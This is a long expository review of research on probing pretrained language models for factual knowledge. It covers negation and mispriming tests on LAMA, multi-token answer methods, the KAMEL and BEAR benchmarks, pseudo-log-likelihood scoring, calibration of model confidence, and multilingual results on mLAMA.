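Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's prompts, as in "The theory of relativity was not developed by [MASK]". They compared each model's answers to the original and negated prompts using overlap and rank correlation. Overlap is the share of facts for which the model's first choice stayed the same. Rank correlation compares the order of all the candidate words, and a value of 1 means the negation left the order unchanged.

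| Facts | BERT-base overlap | BERT-base correlation | BERT-large overlap | BERT-large correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 35.7% | 0.72 | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 52.1% | 0.87 | 45.0% | 0.85 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 58.8% | 0.92 | 54.2% | 0.89 |
| Google-RE, birthplaces | 11.2% | 0.89 | 20.1% | 0.88 |
| SQuAD | 42.9% | 0.90 | 41.9% | 0.87 |

A high correlation could just mean that both prompts are completed by the same type of word. To check this, Kassner and Schütze also compared prompts about different subjects, such as Einstein's birthplace and Newton's. Those correlations were mostly lower, so changing the subject usually affected the predictions more than adding "not" did.

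BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and about 74% after "Birds cannot". It did better on capitals, completing "The capital of X is not" with words like "listed" and "known" instead of cities. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models "largely do not learn the meaning of negation" and mostly predict words that occur with the subject.

However, overlap is not an error rate, because the same answer can be wrong for the original prompt and right for the negated one. If BERT wrongly answers that somebody was born in Rome, "not born in Rome" is true. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) instead count how often a model's first choice for the negated prompt is the database's answer. The table gives their T-REx results in percent.

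| Model | Database's answer first, original prompt | Database's answer first, negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.5 | 22.3 |
| BERT-large | 30.0 | 24.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15.5 | 14.3 |

RoBERTa's scores on the original prompts are well below those in other studies, but comparing the columns is still informative. Adding "not" hardly changed how often either RoBERTa model gave the original answer.

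### Is "Birds cannot fly" a fair test?

"Dante was born in [MASK]" has one correct city, while "Dante was not born in [MASK]" has thousands. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, point out that this puts the negated prompt at a disadvantage when only the model's top prediction counts. People also rarely write where somebody was not born. Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT saw too few negated sentences and relies on similar affirmative ones.

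Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, add that "Birds cannot fly" isn't always a wrong completion. Somebody looking at an ostrich might say it, and an exam could list it as an incorrect option. People reject the sentence because they imagine something like a biology lesson, but the prompt doesn't supply that context.

These objections explain why there is no obvious right answer, but not fully why BERT gives the false one a high probability. People rarely write "Plato" after "Platonism is not named after", yet adding "not" raised BERT-large's probability for "Plato" from about 22% to 79%. A high probability for a word therefore doesn't mean that BERT represents the completed sentence as true, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it as a knowledge base.

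But the same error suggests, if anything, that BERT associates Platonism with Plato strongly enough to outweigh "not". The test can't show where that association came from. BERT could give the same answer to both prompts whether it had learned a fact, seen the two words together often, or used the spelling of "Platonism".

### Negation without stored facts

Gubelmann and Handschuh tested whether models can process negation at all by putting the necessary information in the prompt. One prompt introduces Jessica, an architect who "doesn't like to sail", and continues with "However, she does like to [MASK]", so "sail" would be a wrong answer. Nearly all their models repeated the verb less often after a negated sentence than after an affirmative one. A RoBERTa-large that they had trained further on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences repeated it about 8% of the time after a negated sentence and about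 52% of the time after an affirmative one.

Their affirmative and negated prompts also differed in other words, which could explain some of the effect. Kletz and colleagues built a stricter test from prompts like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [MASK]." They kept only prompts for which the model repeated the first sentence's verb (here, "smoke"), then negated the first sentence, the second or both. As a control, they added "very" before "happy" instead of a negation. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each change made the model stop repeating the verb.

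| Change | Should the verb change? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence negated | Yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Second sentence negated | Yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Both negated | No | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very" added | No | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-base changed its answer far more often for "very" than for a negation. BERT-large changed its answer almost as often for "very" as for a negation in the same sentence, so its apparent success with negation there may only be a response to an extra word. RoBERTa-large came closest to the right pattern, but it still repeated the excluded verb in 17% of cases when the first sentence was negative and 35% when the second was.

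RoBERTa-large therefore has some ability to process negation, even though "not" made little difference to its answers on LAMA. Kletz and colleagues discuss the possible explanation that stored facts override the negation. This could be true of RoBERTa-large, but it is a poor explanation for BERT-base, which also failed when no stored fact was involved.

### Can BERT learn negation?

Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The text described 200 invented subjects with ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". For some subjects, the model saw only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, and had to work out the others. For example, if it had read that a subject was good, it should have inferred that the subject was not bad.

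The model restored about 90% of the adjectives in sentences it had seen. For unseen sentences, the paper gives an accuracy of 20% in one place and about 50% in another. Neither is better than guessing, because half of the adjectives fit any given subject. But when Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as true or false, it got all the unseen ones right. BERT can evidently learn negation from labelled examples, at least in a text with a vocabulary of only 349 tokens, but it didn't learn it by filling in blanks.

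Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to teach negation to the ordinary BERT-base. They gave it pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational [MASK]." The first sentence rules out "soul", and training reduces the probability of that word by minimising an "unlikelihood" loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\log\big(1 - P(x_u \mid x)\big)$$

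Here $x$ is the pair of sentences and $x_u$ is the excluded word. The loss is close to zero when the excluded word is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches one. A second loss kept the model's predictions for affirmative sentences close to the original ones.

The training reduced BERT-base's error rate on negated T-REx prompts from 21.4% to 11.9%, without lowering its score on the ordinary prompts. For instance, the model's first choice for "iOS is not developed by [MASK]" changed from Apple to Microsoft. But the training didn't help BERT-large, whose error rate went from 23.0% to 23.5%. It also didn't help BERT-base when Hosseini and colleagues left out the first sentence of each pair.

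Rezaei and Blanco reduced BERT-base's error rate much further, from 22.3% to 2.4%. They trained it to tell whether the second of two consecutive sentences was the original or a version with a negation added or removed. Its score on the ordinary T-REx prompts fell by less than a point. But they warn that a model could reach an error rate of 0% by answering at random whenever a prompt contains a negation. A low error rate can also hide damage to the model. RoBERTa-large's error rate fell to 0.8% after training on two such tasks, but its ordinary T-REx score fell from 15.5% to 3.7%.

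### Recent results on negation

No one appears to have published a test of ModernBERT on negated cloze prompts. Truong and colleagues (2025) write that small text encoders still don't capture negation properly, and they improved a BERT-based one by training it further on negated text.

Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about passages with negations. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 50.1% for BERT-large and from 54.1% to 68.0% for RoBERTa-large.

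Much of RoBERTa-large's gain may not come from learning about negation. Tan and Blanco also trained the model on ordinary next-sentence prediction with affirmative text, and it reached 63.9%. Rezaei and Blanco had measured 64.9% for RoBERTa-large on the same benchmark without any extra training, so the 54.1% starting point may be unusually low.

Next-word models have trouble with negation too. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that open-weight models often answer negated questions wrongly even though some of their internal components process the negation correctly. Late-layer attention modules favour simple shortcuts, and disabling these modules greatly improved accuracy. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) also found that the attention heads supporting the original answer attend less to it when the prompt is negated. Negation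 can therefore affect these models internally even when they answer wrongly. BERT may be similar, but these experiments didn't test it.

### A wrong word before the question

Kassner and Schütze's second test leaves the prompt intact and puts a misleading word in front of it, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". They call this mispriming, after psychology experiments in which one word influences a person's response to another. They used only facts that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. For "Munich is located in [MASK]", the four variants were:

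- **Random word:** "Dinosaurs?"
- **Same type:** "Somalia?", a correct answer to another question in the relation.
- **Close rival:** "Prussia?", a wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly for this question.
- **Distant rival:** "Prussia?" again, followed by 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know."

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that BERT-large lost.

| Facts | Number | Random word | Same type | Close rival | Distant rival |
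|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Google-RE, birthplaces | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

Kassner and Schütze took this as a sign that BERT relies on "relatively shallow pattern matching" rather than recalling facts. The results for birthplaces support this interpretation. BERT-large gave Moscow, the correct birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, a probability of about 30% and Kiev about 20%. When "Kiev?" was placed before the prompt, the model gave Kiev almost all the probability. A correct answer that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives could easily have been a guess based on the name.

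BERT-large was harder to mislead about capitals, which make up the one-to-one facts. It kept 70% of its correct answers about them even when a close rival was placed before the sentence. This fits the other evidence that it has stored information about capitals, although the rivals may also have been further behind the correct answers to begin with.

The prompts are also rather strange. "Talk? Birds can" looks like a question followed by its answer, and a word that has just appeared in a text is often likely to appear again. Kassner and Schütze assume that people would ignore the extra word, but they didn't test this. They also give a more natural example, in which BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of [MASK]" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

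### Distractors in ordinary sentences

*Sorting through the noise* (Pandia and Ettinger, 2021) tested distraction with more natural wording. The initial prompts were like "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is [MASK]." Every model tested, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, preferred "Paris" to the other capitals in the test. Pandia and Ettinger then added up to three distractors, such as "Rowan lives in Indonesia".

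One related distractor sharply reduced accuracy, and adding more reduced it only slightly further. Unrelated distractors, such as "Rowan drives a car", lowered the probability of the correct answer more gradually. RoBERTa-large was the least affected, but its accuracy also fell.

The position of the distractor mattered too. When the question was about Rowan, who came second in the sentence, the earlier mention of Sebastian and France did much less harm. The models seem to favour words of a suitable type that appear after the person's name, instead of reliably matching each person to a place. Because BERT's predictions depend on context, they improve when a passage contains the answer, but irrelevant words can also make them worse.

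All the models connected France with Paris before Pandia and Ettinger added the distractors, so the models' later errors don't show that this association was missing. The same is true of errors on misprimed LAMA, which uses only questions that BERT-large had already answered correctly.

Irrelevant words also influence much larger models. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) tested 13 GPT and Llama models with prompts such as "He likes yellow. He works as a", which GPT-4o completed with "school bus driver". When the prompt included the irrelevant word, GPT-4o's answer was closer in meaning to that word than its answer without it in 70% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the measure. No effect would give 50%. Most of these prompts have no correct answer, though, so the result doesn't show that irrelevant words make such models get facts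 wrong.

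## How can a probe handle long answers and compare different kinds of model?

A probe can handle answers of any length if it puts each possible answer into the sentence and compares the probabilities of the complete sentences. The same test then works for next-word models, which can't use the words after a blank to fill it. On BEAR, a benchmark built this way, BERT-large scores 19.9%, RoBERTa-large 21.5% and Llama 2 13B 66.9%, compared with 4.7% for random guessing. But the model only has to pick the right answer from a list, and BEAR still favours models trained on Wikipedia.

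### What single-token answers cost

Every LAMA answer is a single token for BERT, but other models split words differently. Wiland and colleagues counted how many LAMA facts a tester would have to discard because another masked model splits the answer into more than one token. The table gives these counts as percentages.

| Relation | XLM-RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 74 | 80 |
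| Musical instrument | 59 | 100 |
| Capital | 46 | 90 |
| Capital of | 32 | 82 |
| Official language | 31 | 45 |
| Instance of | 29 | 67 |
| Average over relations | 32 | 63 |

Most continent facts drop out for both models, presumably because both split "Antarctica".

The figures for RoBERTa may be too high. Its vocabulary stores a word with a space in front separately from the same word without one, and many common words appear only with the space. A count that ignores the space would wrongly treat these words as split into several tokens. Sun and colleagues found about 18,000 tokens that RoBERTa shares with BERT and ELMo, which is hard to reconcile with RoBERTa splitting the name of every musical instrument.

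A fair comparison can use only answers that are single tokens for every model, so each added model can shrink the test. The remaining answers are also unusually easy, because a word normally gets its own token by being common. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) report in *X-FACTR* that more than 75% of Wikidata facts involve names of several tokens.

### Filling several blanks

The obvious way to handle a long answer is to give BERT several [MASK] tokens in a row. The tester then has to decide how many to use, since the number of masks reveals the answer's length, and how to make the predicted tokens fit together.

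Jiang, who also led the work on LPAQA, and colleagues tried one to five blanks for each English prompt and compared three ways of filling them:

- **Independently:** The model fills all the blanks at once. The pieces may not fit together, as in "Barack Obama is a United of president by profession".
- **From left to right:** The model fills one blank at a time and sees the pieces it has already chosen.
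- **Most confident first:** The model fills whichever blank it can predict with the highest probability, then repeats the process with the rest.

For each number of blanks *m*, they added up the log-probabilities $\log c_k$ of the chosen tokens and kept the answer with the highest total:

$$v(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log c_k$$

They tested multilingual BERT, a version trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, on up to 1,000 facts for each of 46 relations. An answer counted as correct if it matched any Wikidata name of any valid object. The table shows the English results in percent. In the last row, the model also revised the tokens with the lowest probabilities, recalculated the probabilities after each change and kept several partial answers as candidates.

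| Method | All facts | Single-token answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| From left to right | 13.5 | 20.4 | 6.6 |
| Most confident first | 13.6 | 19.5 | 7.4 |
| Most confident first, with revision and wider search | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

The most elaborate method doubled the accuracy on longer answers but lost more than half of the correct short ones. It was better at finding fluent long phrases, and these often scored higher than the correct word. For the language that Enrique Iglesias used, the best single-token answer was "Spanish", but this method returned "his own words".

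Telling the model the number of tokens in the answer raised accuracy by 75% on average across the languages tested, though it stayed below 20%. A score from this kind of probe therefore depends heavily on the search procedure. Petroni and colleagues had cited this dependence as their reason for restricting LAMA to single-token answers.

### Restricting the candidates

Many of multilingual BERT's errors were the wrong kind of answer. Jiang and colleagues classified a sample of its English predictions, made with the correct number of blanks. About 22% repeated all or part of the subject's name, and 18% were empty phrases, such as "him" in "Switzerland is named after him". Another 8% were of the wrong type, such as "the 1880s" for the language of an album.

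A tester can prevent such errors by letting the model choose only among suitable answers. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) calls this typed querying. An ordinary LAMA prompt *t* selects the most probable word in the whole vocabulary *V*, whereas typed querying selects from a set *C* of candidates for the relation, such as cities for birthplaces:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{untyped}} = \underset{w \in V}{\arg\max}\; P(w \mid t) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_{\text{typed}} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\; P(c \mid t)$$

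By Jiang and colleagues' classification, restricting answers by type could have prevented about 39% of the English predictions, though the model might then have named the wrong city or language. A fixed list also lets the tester score long answers without having to search for them.

### Questions for next-word models

Next-word models can write answers of any length, but they don't necessarily stop after the answer. Kalo and Fichtel's *KAMEL* deals with this by showing the model up to ten solved examples before each question. In one example, the question is which languages Barack Obama speaks, and the answer is "English;Indonesian" followed by a percent sign to mark the end. The model then gets a question about somebody else and usually copies the format.

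KAMEL has 200 test questions for each of 234 relations. Its answers include years and other numbers, and a question can have up to ten correct answers. Kalo and Fichtel therefore measure precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that it gives. Natalie Portman speaks five languages according to the data. A model that lists three of them and adds Italian has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5. The F1 score combines the two:

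$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

OPT-13B, a next-word model with 13 billion parameters, averaged 17.6% when given ten examples. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 9.7%. On the 40 relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA, the model scored 24.0% on KAMEL's questions and 52.9% on LAMA's.

KAMEL's answers are longer and rarer, and many of its subjects are obscure. OPT-13B got every question about shared borders wrong, and most of those questions concern municipalities rather than countries. The model's guesses for birth years were off by 59 years on average. But KAMEL still has the problem of common answers. OPT-13B scored 93% on animal breeds because most of the animals are racehorses and therefore Thoroughbreds.

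The format is also useless for BERT, which doesn't write answers, so KAMEL can't compare the two kinds of model.

### How BEAR works

Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR for both kinds. It turns each fact into a set of complete sentences, one for each possible answer, and counts the fact as correct if the true sentence gets the highest score. They illustrate this with four sentences about Uganda's capital:

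| Sentence | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

Kampala wins here, although it might not have been the model's first choice in an open test.

BEAR has 7,731 facts from 60 relations. To build it, two of the researchers independently went through KAMEL's 234 relations and removed about two thirds. They dropped relations whose answers change over time, such as where a person lives, and those for which Wikidata often lists only some of the correct answers, such as what an object is made of. They also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its manufacturer.

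Within each BEAR relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model can't score better by defaulting to one answer. The 46 many-to-one relations each have roughly 150 facts and between 5 and 25 possible answers, about 23 on average. The 14 one-to-one relations have up to 60 possible answers, each correct for one fact. Each relation has three templates, and the BEAR score is the share of all facts the model gets right, averaged over the templates. LAMA's score instead gives each relation equal weight.

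A larger version has 40,916 facts from 78 relations. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 of these facts against other sources and confirmed 96. About 11% of the facts still had more than one correct answer on the list, compared with 35% of LAMA's T-REx facts, for which the list is BERT's whole vocabulary.

### Scoring a sentence with a masked model

A next-word model gives a whole sentence a log-probability, but a masked model doesn't, because it learned to predict each token from both sides. BEAR uses the pseudo-log-likelihood instead, which masks the tokens of a sentence *x* one at a time and adds up their log-probabilities:

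$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token *t* masked. The sum is useful for ranking sentences, but it isn't the logarithm of a true probability.

Masking one token at a time gives words of several tokens scores that are too high. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", and any two of these pieces make the third very easy to predict, so all three get high probabilities. Carina Kauf and Anna Ivanova proposed a correction in 2023, which BEAR adopts. When masking a token, the tester also masks all later tokens of the same word. The model then has to predict "so" with all three pieces masked, "##uven" with "so" visible but "##ir" masked, and "##ir" with both earlier pieces visible.

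The correction applies only within a word. When BERT predicts "Buenos", "Aires" is still unmasked, and vice versa, so names made of several words probably keep an undeserved advantage. The correction also made little difference to the BEAR scores, at least when the log-probabilities were summed.

A sum of token log-probabilities gets lower with each extra token, but averaging them instead favours long words, because their later pieces are easy to predict and pull the average up. Suppose "gift" has a log-probability of −3, while the pieces of "souvenir" have −5, −1 and 0. The sums are −3 and −6, so "gift" is about 20 times as probable. The averages are −3 and −2, which would put "souvenir" first. Averaging also gave lower accuracy in Wiland and colleagues' experiments.

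Scoring only the answer's tokens would take much less computation, but it lowered accuracy significantly. With a masked model, the scores of the other tokens carry information too, because BERT can predict "Uganda" more easily when "Kampala" is in the sentence. BEAR therefore partly tests whether the model can infer the subject from the answer, which LAMA never did.

### The scores

The table shows BEAR scores in percent for some of the 22 models that Wiland and colleagues tested.

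| Model | Type | Parameters | BEAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | next-word | 13 billion | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | next-word | 1.6 billion | 26.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 355 million | 21.5 |
| BERT-large | masked | 335 million | 19.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | next-word | 355 million | 19.0 |
| BERT-base | masked | 109 million | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | 125 million | 16.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | masked | 561 million | 14.3 |
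| GPT-2 | next-word | 137 million | 13.5 |
| Random choice | – | – | 4.7 |

To correct a score for chance, assume that a model knows a share *k* of the facts and picks at random for the rest. If random choice succeeds with probability *c*, the expected score is $p = k + (1-k)c$. Solving for *k* gives BERT-large's corrected score:

$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c} = \frac{0.199 - 0.047}{1 - 0.047} \approx 0.159$$

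BERT-large scores about 20%, which would correspond to knowledge of about 16% of the facts if its other answers were random. They probably aren't, because names and topics could often help it narrow the list of answers, even though BEAR removed the most obvious giveaways. A typical list has about 23 answers, and a model that could always narrow it to five, including the right one, would also score 20% by picking one of the five at random.

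BioGPT, a next-word model trained only on titles and abstracts of medical papers, gives some idea of how well a model can score with little general knowledge. It scored 10.8% on BEAR, more than twice the chance level. It may have learned some of the tested facts from medical papers, but it more likely got many of its answers right by informed guessing.

### BERT and RoBERTa, again

On LAMA's T-REx facts, Sun and colleagues measured 32.5% for BERT-base and 24.7% for RoBERTa-base, a gap of 7.8 points, compared with 2.0 points on BEAR. Scores on BEAR are lower overall, which shrinks all differences, but the relative gap is smaller too. RoBERTa-base's score is 76% of BERT-base's on LAMA and 89% on BEAR. BERT-large was almost 7 points ahead of RoBERTa-large in Cao and colleagues' LAMA experiments, but it is 1.6 points behind on BEAR.

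Sun and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa did badly on LAMA because of its larger vocabulary, which is built from smaller units. This would fit the change in results on BEAR, which lets every model split the answers in its own way. However, Wiland and colleagues also scored LAMA's facts with BEAR's sentence method, using only the relations and templates that both tests share. The models still differed more on LAMA's facts than on BEAR's, so the choice of facts must matter too. They think models trained on Wikipedia have an advantage on LAMA because its facts come from there.

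### ModernBERT

In 2026, Kissling and colleagues ran BEAR on 21 next-word and 8 masked models, with five templates per relation instead of three. ModernBERT-large scored 22.0%, the best of the masked models, but only slightly ahead of RoBERTa-large (21.1%) and BERT-large (19.3%). ModernBERT-base scored 16.8%, less than the older and smaller BERT-base (18.1%). ModernBERT's redesign of BERT has therefore done little to improve this kind of factual knowledge. Among the next-word models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2% and Qwen3.5 9B scored 51.0%.

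### Does confidence match accuracy?

A model used as a knowledge base should indicate which of its answers are reliable. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

BEAR makes this easy to check because the softmax function turns the sentence scores into percentages. In the Uganda example, Kampala gets about 65%, Bandar Seri Begawan 26%, Thimphu 7% and Buenos Aires 2%. The highest percentage is the simplest measure of the model's confidence.

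Kissling and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence, divided them into 20 groups of equal size and averaged the differences between confidence and accuracy. The average difference was 45 percentage points for BERT-large and 40 for ModernBERT-large. It was 27 for OPT-350M, a next-word model about as accurate as BERT-large, and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most models were overconfident, especially the masked ones.

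Kissling and colleagues blame the pseudo-log-likelihood, and a simple case supports them. Take a text of only two words, *a* and *b*, that are strongly associated. Its true log-probability includes their pointwise mutual information (PMI) once, but the pseudo-log-likelihood includes it twice, because each word helps to predict the other:

$$\log P(a,b) = \log P(a) + \log P(b) + \text{PMI}(a,b)$$

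$$\log P(a \mid b) + \log P(b \mid a) = \log P(a) + \log P(b) + 2\,\text{PMI}(a,b)$$

If "Kampala" fits "Uganda" better than "Thimphu" does, this roughly doubles Kampala's advantage. The ranking often stays the same, but the top answer's percentage becomes too high.

They also tried other measures of confidence. One, the margin, is the difference between the two highest percentages. Another combines the five templates. It adds up the confidence of every template that produced the final answer and divides the total by five:

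$$C_{\text{average}}(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}] \, C(\tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the answer from template *i*, $C(\tilde{y}_i)$ is its confidence, and $\hat{y}$ is the final answer. If only two templates give $\hat{y}$, the result can't exceed 40%.

They compared the measures using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one. The table pairs masked models with next-word models of similar accuracy.

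| Masked model | Next-word model | Accuracy (%) | Brier score, margin | Brier score, five templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | OPT-125M | 16.0 / 15.6 | 0.291 / 0.186 | 0.162 / 0.130 |
| BERT-base | GPT-2 medium | 18.1 / 18.4 | 0.276 / 0.179 | 0.205 / 0.110 |
| BERT-large | OPT-350M | 19.3 / 19.0 | 0.285 / 0.177 | 0.196 / 0.127 |
| RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 large | 21.1 / 21.5 | 0.278 / 0.163 | 0.158 / 0.116 |
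| ModernBERT-base | Gemma 3 270M | 16.8 / 15.5 | 0.289 / 0.224 | 0.152 / 0.116 |
| ModernBERT-large | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 22.0 / 21.6 | 0.262 / 0.182 | 0.148 / 0.115 |

The next-word model scored better in every pair on both measures. Averaging over the five templates gave every model its best Brier score. But using the spread of the five answers worked better for seven of the eight masked models when judged by the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

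Even BERT's best Brier scores are poor. A model that is right 19.3% of the time could get 0.156 by reporting 19.3% confidence in every answer. BERT-large's score of 0.196 is worse, assuming its final answers are right about as often as its answers to single templates.

The improvement from averaging is also hard to interpret. When the templates disagreed, Kissling and colleagues used the answer with the *lowest* confidence. This probably selects many low-confidence wrong answers, which improve the Brier score.

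### What a list no longer tests

BEAR gives the model a list of possible answers of the right type, so it doesn't test whether the model can come up with the answer or its type. Dufter and colleagues' fastText vectors matched BERT-base on LAMA when the possible answers were limited in this way. Running the same vectors on BEAR would show how many of its facts a model can get right just by choosing the answer most closely associated with the subject.

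Some of Llama 2 13B's errors on BEAR look like such choices. It gave Turkey a 60% probability of being the place where Kazım Ayvaz died, and gave Sweden, the correct answer, 1%. Ayvaz was a Turkish Olympic medallist born in Turkey. If he had died there, the same guess would have counted as knowledge.

A result also depends on the other answers in the list. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that support certain BEAR facts. Removing text sometimes corrected a model's wrong answer. For example, a model trained on less text about Warsaw could rank Prague first as the capital of the Czech Republic because Warsaw had become a less likely answer, even though the model had learned nothing more about Prague.

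They also used a stricter score, which counts a fact only if the right answer ranks first with all three templates. By this score, GPT-2 medium gets 10.1% of BEAR right, about half of the 19.0% that Wiland and colleagues reported.

Passing this stricter test doesn't show that a model learned the fact from a sentence stating it. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at 3,221 facts whose subject and object appear together in at least ten Wikipedia sentences. A model trained on the full text got 20.5% of them right, or about 660. They then removed every sentence that named both a fact's subject and its object, and sentences that named only one of them unless that name was very common. A model trained on the remaining text still got 17.3% right, and about 400 of its correct answers were among the first model's 660.

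These answers may be informed guesses, but the filter also left some of the evidence in the text, because it would have kept sentences like "He was born in Paris" that don't name the person. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance.

### The remaining tilt towards Wikipedia

Wiland and colleagues tried to avoid facts that only an encyclopedia would mention. They preferred subjects with Wikipedia pages in several languages, and for most relations they kept the subjects with the most page views. But both criteria measure fame on Wikipedia itself, and the researchers acknowledge that models trained on Wikipedia probably still have an advantage.

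That advantage appears to be large. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-type model with 355 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens, all from Wikipedia. It scored 30.4% on BEAR, while the original GPT-2 medium, which is the same size but was trained on web pages, scored 19.0%.

Sindlinger and colleagues counted how many of BEAR's 7,731 facts had a subject and object that appeared together in at least ten sentences. They found 3,221 in 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, but only 601 in 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed texts. Ordinary web text might contain more of these pairs than Common Corpus does.

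Wiland and colleagues noted that masked models did slightly better than next-word models of similar size, and suggested that learning from both sides of a blank may capture facts more effectively. But BERT's training text was mostly Wikipedia, and Christoph and colleagues' next-word model beat BERT-large by more than 10 points after a single pass through a newer and larger Wikipedia. They trained four next-word designs of roughly this size on the same text, which scored from 30.4% to 34.4%, but they didn't train a masked model. Training one on that text would be the most direct way to test whether filling in blanks helps a model learn facts.

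## Do the results hold in other languages, specialist fields and at later dates?

The scores mostly don't hold in other languages, specialist fields or at later dates, though the criticisms still apply. In 32 languages, multilingual BERT got less than 60% as many facts right as it did in English. In one biomedical test, the best model scored 7.3%, below the 8.9% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Models trained on news up to 2018 couldn't predict facts that changed afterwards. Models often gave default answers in all three settings, but the tests themselves caused some of the low scores.

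### Translating LAMA

A model that stored facts independently of English wording should be able to produce them in other languages. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze tested this in *Multilingual LAMA* with a translated benchmark, mLAMA. They translated the templates with Google Translate, leaving the slots in place, and took the names from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. Many names had no translation, so they kept only the 53 languages in which they could translate more than 20% of the facts. Across those languages, they translated an average of 43%.

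They gave multilingual BERT (mBERT) a list of possible answers for each relation. For names of several tokens, they averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens. Each language has a different set of facts $T_\ell$, so they divided mBERT's score in language $\ell$ by its English score on the same facts:

$$\text{relative score}(\ell) = \frac{\text{P@1}_{\ell}(T_\ell)}{\text{P@1}_{\text{English}}(T_\ell)}$$

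The results ranged from about 20% to almost 100%. Kassner and colleagues considered 21 languages reasonable and found 32 below 60%.

Bad translations seem to explain little of this gap. A single French template can't be right for every country, because the preposition changes with the country ("à Chypre", "au Mexique", "en Inde"). But when native speakers corrected the German, Hindi and Japanese templates, scores rose by at most 1.3 points. Machine-translated templates also scored a point higher than X-FACTR's human translations on the 14 languages both cover.

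Script may matter more. Keleg and Magdy note that the eleven best-scoring languages all use the Latin alphabet, as do more than 78% of the entries in mBERT's vocabulary. Nearly all of the lowest-scoring languages use other scripts. mBERT may have learned less about names in those scripts, or the scoring method may work poorly for names split into many tokens.

### Answers that follow the language of the question

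The language of the prompt also changed mBERT's default answers. The table shows its most frequent answers to "[X] was created in [Y]" for the same facts in four languages, and how many times it gave each one.

| Prompt language | Most frequent answer | Second most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| English | Japan (170) | Italy (56) |
| German | Germany (217) | Japan (70) |
| Italian | Italy (167) | Japan (92) |
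| Dutch | Netherlands (172) | Italy (50) |

Other defaults were the same in all four languages. mBERT's most common answer was Microsoft for the developer of a piece of software and FIFA for the organisation a subject belonged to.

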